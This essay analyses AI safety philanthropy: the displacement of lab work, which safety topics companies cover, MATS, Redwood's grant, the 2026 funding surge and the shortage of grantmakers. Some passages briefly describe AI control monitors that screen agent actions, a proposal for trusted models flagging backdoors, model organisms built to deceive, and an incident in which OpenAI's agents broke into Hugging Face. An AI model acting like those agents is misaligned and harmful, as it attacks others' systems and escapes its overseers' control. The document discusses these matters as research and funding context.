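Displacement occurs when a grant pays for work that someone else would have paid for. Suppose a foundation has $10 million and two proposals. Without the grant, there is a 70% chance that a lab would do the first project a year later and a 30% chance that nobody ever would. No lab would do the second. Assume both would succeed and their results would stay useful for five years before newer models made them obsolete.

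The second grant gives the world five years of a method it would not otherwise have had. The first gives it, on average,

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2 years

An extra year of the first method therefore costs $4.5 million, compared with $2 million for the second. The first method is the better purchase only if it does at least about 2.3 times as much good in each year of use.

The size of the loss depends on how long the results stay useful:

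| Useful life of the results | Extra years, work a lab might do | Extra years, work no lab would do | First as a share of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 years | 1.3 | 2 | 65% |
| 5 years | 2.2 | 5 | 44% |
| 10 years | 3.7 | 10 | 37% |

A donor who expects superintelligence within two years has less reason to worry about displacement than one who expects it in 2045, because a year's head start is a large part of the time the first donor expects to have left.

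The comparison can also reverse, because a lab that would never have done a piece of research may not use the results either. If labs have a 60% chance of adopting the first method and a 20% chance of adopting the second, the first grant buys 1.3 extra years of expected use and the second buys one.

The grant's effect also depends on how the lab spends the money it saves. If its own version of the first project would also have cost $10 million, the grant saves it $7 million on average. If the lab spent half of that on other safety research, it would add $3.5 million of work that the foundation did not choose. If it spent all of it on making models more capable, the foundation would have subsidised the race it was worried about.

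### Which topics companies cover

Nobody can observe the 70% in that example, but a donor can look at what companies publish and how they might benefit from it. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted by topic 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They also considered how each topic would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products.

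| Topic | Papers | Main effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Better human feedback | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Attracts technical staff and may lead to better designs |
| Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks | 10 | Opens up high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Helps to satisfy regulators |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Could make agents less useful |
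| Honesty | 3 | Makes answers more dependable |
| Safety by design | 2 | Brings no likely gain in the near term |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Helps with privacy law |
| Model organisms | 1 | Risks bad publicity and legal liability |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Protects little, since blame for failures is unclear |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | Could allow the use of models that might be misaligned |

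Human feedback and interpretability accounted for 50 of the 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues singled out three topics with few or no papers, which were model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They thought companies were unlikely to gain much more reason to study them. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a fault, such as deceptiveness, in order to study it. Companies might avoid this research because a court could find them negligent if they knew about a danger and it later caused harm. Multi-agent safety deals with AI systems that interact, and safety by design looks for kinds of AI that would be easier to prove safe than today's neural networks.

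The counts are only a rough guide because they leave out unpublished research, and companies have good reason to keep some work on robustness secret, since the details would help attackers. The zero for multi-agent safety is partly a result of the search method, which missed DeepMind's related work on cooperation between AI systems for reasons such as titles without the right keywords or a first author who worked elsewhere. Counts for broad topics can also hide gaps. Within human feedback, the most crowded category, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods that already improved products and to neglect speculative ones such as debate, so a donor might find neglected work even there.

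A later count, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, covers 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers up to 2025. It uses a language model to label each title as safety, capabilities or other, so it cannot show which safety topics have grown. Individual projects suggest the 2024 list is now partly out of date.

Model organisms are no longer such a clear gap, at least at Anthropic, whose researchers built them for the 2025 auditing game and for their study of the attack on Hugging Face. Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this, since Anthropic researchers pioneered the approach. Delaney and colleagues also correctly expected more company work on honesty, such as OpenAI's training against covert actions.

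Companies now have more reason to study multi-agent safety as well. When hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was clearly accountable. But if agents from different companies cause damage together, responsibility is as unclear as it was in 2024, so research on such cases probably still needs outside money. Safety by design seems to have changed least. The new institutes working on proofs and guarantees are mostly outside the labs.

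A donor who treated the 2024 list as current could therefore fund work that Anthropic is already doing. Companies took up some neglected topics once their own agents began causing problems, and a forecast of how much company work the next grant will displace has to allow for such changes.

### A student project that became MATS

In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project run by students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The students wanted a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The project became MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), whose first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and accepts 4% to 7% of applicants.

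MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, says they make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes, though he gives no numbers. This evidence of the programme's success comes from MATS and its funder, who probably know the programme well but both benefit if other donors believe it works.

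Even if the 80% is exact, it includes people who would have gone into AI safety without MATS. MATS turns away at least 93% of applicants, so it can choose people who were likely to enter the field anyway. Suppose that 60% of the applicants who narrowly missed a place also ended up in AI safety. MATS would then have added 20 people to the field for every 100 it trained. At a hypothetical cost of $50,000 per participant, each added person would have cost $250,000, four times the $62,500 calculated by crediting MATS with all 80. MATS may also have made its alumni better researchers, which a count of jobs would not show.

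The later graduates can't all be credited to the first $250,000 either, because the programme needed much more money to grow. That grant may still have been unusually good if the project would have folded without it. But Berger chose MATS as an example of a small grant that became important, and the cost of such a success has to include the grants that did not. If a foundation makes 20 grants of $250,000 and one succeeds as MATS did, that success cost $5 million, which could still be a bargain.

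### Redwood and the Hugging Face investigation

The second grant is much larger. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research with $36 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company brought in Redwood and one other outside organisation to investigate.

Stan's phrase "the grant that bought the investigation" claims too much, because the money supports a research organisation and the investigation was one of its projects. METR also investigated, so OpenAI would have had an outside investigation without Redwood. Redwood's contribution is whatever it found, or made more credible, beyond the work of METR and OpenAI's staff. A second opinion on the same records can be very useful if the first is wrong, but much less useful if the two agree.

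The grant did give Redwood a team that was ready when OpenAI called. If a foundation had waited for a serious incident before funding investigators, it would have had to find and train them while the evidence went stale. This benefit is hard to see in advance, so a funder who demanded a validated result from every grant each year might have cut the funding before the team was needed.

This claim of impact depends less on the word of the funder and the grantee than the claim for MATS does, because OpenAI chose Redwood. The choice suggests that OpenAI thought Redwood was competent, though a company might also prefer investigators it feels comfortable dealing with. It does not show that the investigation made any later model safer. To show that, someone would have to identify a change OpenAI made because of Redwood's findings and test whether it worked.

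### An outside idea inside the labs

Redwood's researchers also helped develop control, an idea that companies now use. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on control, and knew of only one paper anywhere that explicitly used the term in this sense, with Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt as lead author. In one of the paper's proposals, a weaker model that people can assume to be safe reads code written by a stronger one and flags possible backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take up control if outsiders showed it was promising.

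By August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at a time on its main internal platform, and an automated monitor screened every action before it happened. The monitor made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000 actions, or at least 21,000. A second system reviewed the records afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. OpenAI's monitor for Astra has a similar design.

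It is harder to show that Redwood's work led to these monitors. A company with 30,000 agents on its own systems would want some way to stop them, even without research on control. Delaney and colleagues also note that the screening method resembles earlier work in which models helped people evaluate other models. If Anthropic would otherwise have built the same monitor six months later, outside research only sped up its arrival, but those six months could matter a great deal when the number of agents is growing quickly.

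The account of what the monitors do comes from the company that runs them, so it is better evidence that they are used than that they help. The number of blocked actions does not show how many were dangerous or how many dangerous ones got through. The $36 million also may not have contributed to the idea. Greenblatt and his colleagues had published it by 2024, so the grant could have helped only if it was already paying for their work.

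### Independence and access

Outside researchers are most valuable where a company would prefer not to know the answer. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company has an incentive to design safety tests that its own models will pass. Paying an outside firm to write the tests only partly solves this, because companies may prefer firms with easier tests. They suggest that governments and philanthropists support work on evaluations even if companies already do plenty of it. Duplication is useful in this kind of work, so the displacement calculation understates what a grant adds.

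The need for independent checks may grow. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Common standards could improve on what each company does now, but someone who doesn't depend on the founders should check whether the standards are strict enough.

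Employees can find it hard to criticise a company while they work there. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, wrote publicly as he resigned in 2026 that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", according to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. A researcher with philanthropic funding would not have to resign to publish the same view, but could lose access to a company's models.

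Limited access is the main weakness of work done outside the companies. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would have far more information than METR's reviewers had for the August risk report. But the arrangement is voluntary, and evaluators who depend on a company for both access and pay would have two reasons to soften their criticism. Donors could remove the financial reason by paying the evaluators' salaries.

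Donors can do much less about computing power. Anthropic spent an average of about $49 million a day on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so Redwood's grant would have covered less than 18 hours. Business Today reported that when OpenAI gave money to the Alignment Project, it argued that frontier labs are best placed to do research that needs large-scale computing and advanced models, and that independent teams should explore other ideas. This division of labour suits OpenAI, but the costs make it hard to avoid for much experimental work. A grant goes further on theory, small open models and test design than on repeating a lab's largest experiments.

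Outside investigators may also find it harder to stay independent of the companies' money. Berger expects fortunes made in AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Stan worries that the investigators' budgets will then rise and fall with the value of the companies they investigate. In the worst case, a damaging report could lower a company's share price and reduce the wealth of the donors who funded it. Foundations could reduce this risk by selling AI shares early or paying grantees several years in advance.

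### Training people for the labs

If many MATS alumni join AI companies, philanthropists are paying for training that some of the world's richest start-ups could afford to provide. Whether this is a waste depends on what limits the size of the companies' safety teams. Suppose the companies have 50 safety jobs to fill in a year and could find 50 suitable people without MATS. MATS then changes who gets the jobs but not how many people do the work, although the companies may end up with better researchers. If they could find only 35 suitable people without MATS, the programme adds 15 people to the work.

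The labs could settle the matter by publishing how many safety jobs they advertise and how many stay unfilled. Until they do, the best evidence is indirect. Resolution, which competes for the same people, says experienced researchers are scarce, which is a reason to train more. But new graduates lack that experience, and outside groups lose some of their best people to labs that offer more pay and better models.

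Unlike outsiders, alumni who join a lab can try a method on an unreleased model and argue for it with the people who decide whether to use it, which improves the odds of adoption. But the company then decides what they work on and can move them to other projects. A donor who wants researchers both inside and outside the companies could keep funding the training and also pay for long-term posts at universities and independent groups, so that graduates who would rather stay outside can afford to.

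## The rise in safety funding in 2025 and 2026

Philanthropic funders expected to give more than three times as much to AI safety in 2026 as in 2025. If good projects were already running out, the extra money should have gone to noticeably worse ones, so the increase is a rough test of whether returns are diminishing. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, says it still finds plenty of projects worth funding and lacks the staff to find more. But it is judging its own work, and it made its clearest claim about quality before most of the increase happened.

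### How much money there is

The table gives rough estimates from mid-2026, based mostly on what funders have published.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that part-owns OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
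| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons, launched in 2026 | $0 | $20 million |

The rows add up to about $535 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. Some money is counted twice because these funders also give to and through one another, but this probably changes the totals only slightly. The individual forecasts are less certain. Longview's forecast is double the amount it moved in the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation's is a guess at how much of a planned $1 billion for all causes will go to safety.

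Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion on track for 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025. These figures cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field), whereas the $400 million in the table is the sum of published grants from two Coefficient funds.

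A commitment can also cover more than one year of spending. Coefficient's $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is for three years. If grantees spent every commitment evenly over two years, starting in the year Coefficient made it, their spending would rise from about $260 million in 2025 to $675 million in 2026. Much of the research that the 2026 money pays for has not been done yet.

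### What Anthropic's listing has added

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company had priced them at $83 (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026), and they closed the first day at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The same shares were worth about $150 billion when trading opened and $131 billion when it closed. That fall of about $19 billion was almost 20 times what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

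Donors can spend little of this yet. Anthropic's co-founders may have to wait up to a year before selling, and most other holders up to 180 days, though staff who aren't founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings immediately. The company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund and matches its employees' gifts of stock. In the days after the listing, charities were preparing for donations but did not expect an immediate windfall.

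Only part of the money will go to AI safety. Charities working on global poverty and animal welfare also hope for a share, and the US Treasury Secretary said at least one co-founder would give to a savings programme for American children. The $40 billion a year projected by Coefficient's chief executive covers all of American philanthropy, and Stan notes that the figure comes from a model and is not a commitment.

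In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Chuzeville (2026) tried to estimate safety's share. In the main scenario, funding available for AI safety rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion that year. The field's capacity doesn't catch up with the available funding until 2033, by which time about $20 billion has built up unspent.

The model's results are very sensitive to its assumptions. If the co-founders owned one percentage point more of Anthropic, annual safety funding would rise by $326 million, about one and a half times the model's figure for the whole field in 2025. The estimate of what the field can use may also be too low. Coefficient alone is on track to commit more than $0.92 billion two years earlier, though it will pay this out over several years and probably defines safety more broadly.

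### Who decides where it goes

A field's absorptive capacity is the amount it can spend in a year before a lack of people, projects or evaluators makes further spending wasteful. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint. Mendel (2025), a member of its technical safety team, reports in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that the team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and would exceed $140 million in 2025. The team had three grant investigators, so each was responsible for about $47 million.

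Julian Hazell, who worked on Coefficient's AI policy grants until early 2026, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. But he had regularly seen proposals that seemed good enough to fund get turned down or wait too long because nobody had time to examine them. He thinks the field is still far from being limited mainly by money or ideas.

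*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post for Coefficient, claims that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that person the money would usually sit in an account for another year. A recruiter has a reason to stress how much a new employee would matter, but Coefficient had extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

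A commenter who sometimes helps to choose SFF's grants found this hard to believe. SFF hires people for a month or two to give millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. The commenter named five groups, including METR and MATS, that could each use another $10 million, and argued that if finding such grants is easy, Coefficient's current staff should be able to do it, and if it is hard, SFF may be doing harm.

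A Coefficient grantmaker gave four reasons why a good group might still be short of money:

1. The group wants money from other funders, so that it depends less on Coefficient.
2. It could do some good with more money, but less per dollar than Coefficient requires.
3. It has only recently become able to use more, and Coefficient can't reassess every grantee every few months.
4. It is waiting for Coefficient to consider a renewal or a larger grant.

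More grantmakers would help with the third and fourth. The second is a case of diminishing returns, in which some good groups already have enough money that the next dollar would do more elsewhere. According to the reply, the new staff would also spend much of their time identifying gaps and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far longer per grant than answering applications.

The supply of projects also limits spending. Peter Favaloro, then a technical grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back its spending, but said the team found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start when it looked for ones it was missing. According to Coefficient's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they would like to see.

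Suppose donors have $1 billion to give in a year, good teams could use $700 million of it, and 20 grantmakers can each place $30 million. The grantmakers place $600 million in total, so another $100 million from a new donor would change nothing. Three more grantmakers would add $90 million of useful spending, a fourth would add $10 million, and a fifth would add none because the good teams would have all they could use. So even if each new grantmaker moves $30 million now, that may stop being true after a few hires.

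### Whether the grants have become worse

Mendel says that the technical team roughly tripled both its staff and its grants in a year, and that the distribution of impact per dollar "stayed about the same". If he is right, the team had been missing excellent grants as well as mediocre ones, which would be evidence against a steep fall in returns. But because staff and grants grew together, this doesn't show that the original staff could have spent three times as much equally well.

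Mendel wrote this before the end of 2025, so it also doesn't cover the rise to $1 billion. And if returns are logarithmic in total spending to date, the effect of one year's increase would be hard to notice. If the field had spent $2 billion in total and then spent another $500 million, the marginal return would fall by a fifth. A grantmaker comparing memories of two very different sets of projects could easily miss a drop of that size.

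His main example is a researcher who asked for $10,000 of computing power. After several conversations, Mendel gave him and a colleague $1 million for a more ambitious project. They founded Theorem, a company that works on mathematically checking software, and later raised money at a high valuation. The founders say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant, which is good evidence that it changed their plans. The high valuation is much weaker evidence that the company will make AI safer.

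Ajeya Cotra, who led the technical grantmaking in 2024, has said such bets are hard to judge. She told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that most technical grant decisions between 2015 and 2022 depended on whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. The team had no detailed account of how a line of research, if it worked, would help prevent an AI takeover. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and its foundation stopped paying grantees, she made about 50 emergency grants in roughly six weeks.

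Choosing people by their track record is reasonable when nobody knows which ideas will work. But it may become less reliable as a budget grows, because funders have to go beyond the researchers they already know. It also makes failure hard to learn from. If someone pointed out that interpretability had not achieved much in four years, Cotra wanted a better answer than that a funder should support a range of things.

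She tried a more demanding approach with a call for difficult, realistic tests of AI agents. The call specified what a good test would look like and led to $25 million in grants. She was fairly happy with the outcome but acknowledged that a critic could say she might have funded twice as much, across ten areas, with less effort. She described her wider attempt to run the programme this way as "not a wild success". A grantmaker responsible for $47 million a year has even less time to study each idea.

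Coefficient has since sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and the first $10 million for the Mathematical AI Safety Institute took 12 days from the first conversation. Faster approval saves time for applicants and staff, and most of the lost scrutiny may have added little. But a funder with more money than it could carefully give out would also speed up approval.

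Returns on funding can fall even if every project is as good as before, because the same work can become more expensive. Coefficient encourages its grantees to budget for more computing power and for salaries high enough to compete for the best people. If a group's grant triples and the cost of each researcher rises by half, the group can employ only twice as many researchers. The higher pay may attract people who would otherwise have worked on making models more capable, or it may only raise the cost of researchers already in the field.

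### What an outside evaluation would need

All these judgements come from funders, former employees or people hoping to recruit more grantmakers. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money could take years to spend, but it also discloses that Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder. The warning may still be right, but it isn't independent confirmation.

Outside reviewers would need a sample of grants from before and after the increase, with staff's original reasons for each grant and what they expected it to achieve. The reviewers should not depend on Coefficient for funding, and they should judge results without knowing which year's budget paid for them. They would also need access to confidential records, since Hazell says many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to publish. Comparing narrowly accepted proposals with narrowly rejected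 ones would show what the marginal grants in each year added.

The number of grants limits what even a good evaluation could detect. Suppose 30% of the earlier grants led to a result that outsiders confirmed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15%, an evaluation would need about 120 grants from each period. Detecting a fall to 20% would take about 290 from each. Coefficient published 226 AI safety grants in 2025. With about that many grants from each period, an evaluation would probably detect a halving of the success rate but could easily miss a fall of a third.

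A success rate would also give a $50,000 grant the same weight as the $160 million for Resolution, which is up to 16% of the year's expected total. Most of Coefficient's grants over $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks date from 2026. The return on the year's money will depend heavily on how a few of those grants turn out, so an evaluator would have to wait a few years for results and then study each one individually.

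### Spending on politics instead

Some campaigners think alignment research can't absorb billions of dollars because only a few thousand people work on AI risk. They would put most of the new money into films, advertising and lobbying, industries with experience spending such sums. They also argue that safety methods remain optional until the law requires companies to use them. By one campaigner's count, the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety spent $310,000.

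The argument about adoption is good. If companies ignore a method that works, a law requiring them to use it could do more than developing another method. But an industry's ability to spend money quickly doesn't show that the money will achieve anything. The field's largest film so far grossed about $713,000 in American cinemas, or roughly 64,000 tickets. Campaigners blame the lack of a streaming deal and of sustained publicity, but the low sales could also mean that people are hard to interest in the subject, however much is spent.

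The number of researchers is also less of a limit than this argument assumes. A great deal of money can go to computing power, and AI agents can now do some of the research, though people still have to choose the questions and design the tests.

### Building ahead of the money

Coefficient wants safety organisations to grow before the next wave of donations arrives. It reasons that they need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than the same amount in two years. A grant could then be worthwhile even if it produced little research at first, because it would prepare a group to use later money well.

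*Project Tailwind* is Coefficient Giving's most direct attempt to create that capacity. The funder calls top talent the bottleneck and is looking for people to found new AI safety organisations. It offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, with more in exceptional cases. Talent scouts search for candidates, and anyone who refers a successful founder can earn a bounty. Strong applicants may go straight to a short pitch meeting, after which Coefficient Giving aims to decide and pay quickly.

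Tailwind addresses the shortage of founders but adds to the work of grantmakers. Coefficient did not know how many people would respond to its first call and warned that it would not answer every submission. New organisations will also need experienced researchers. Coefficient hopes some founders will come from frontier labs. This would put more people to work outside the labs but could weaken the safety teams those founders leave.

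The field has grown before because people expected funding. FTX's foundation gave generously and set a low bar for grants, which encouraged people to enter the field and start projects. When FTX collapsed, promised grants disappeared and applicants turned to the remaining funders. By mid-2023, funders had more promising applications than they could afford, according to Wentworth's *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, which relied mostly on word of mouth.

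Even then, money was not equally short everywhere. The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supported individuals and small projects, had made 135 AI safety grants in 2022, averaging $38,000, and was short of cash. Open Philanthropy had made 53, averaging about $1.3 million, and some of its staff said it had too few grantmakers to give money away faster. But Open Philanthropy had also raised its standard for grants because there was less money overall.

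The money expected now has a firmer basis than FTX's did, because Anthropic's shares trade publicly and the co-founders have announced their pledge. It could still arrive late, lose much of its value or go to other causes. An organisation that triples its staff on a two-year grant in 2026 will need new money in 2028, when Chuzeville's model assumes the large donations will begin. If they don't, Coefficient will have to choose between supporting the larger field alone and letting some of the new organisations close.
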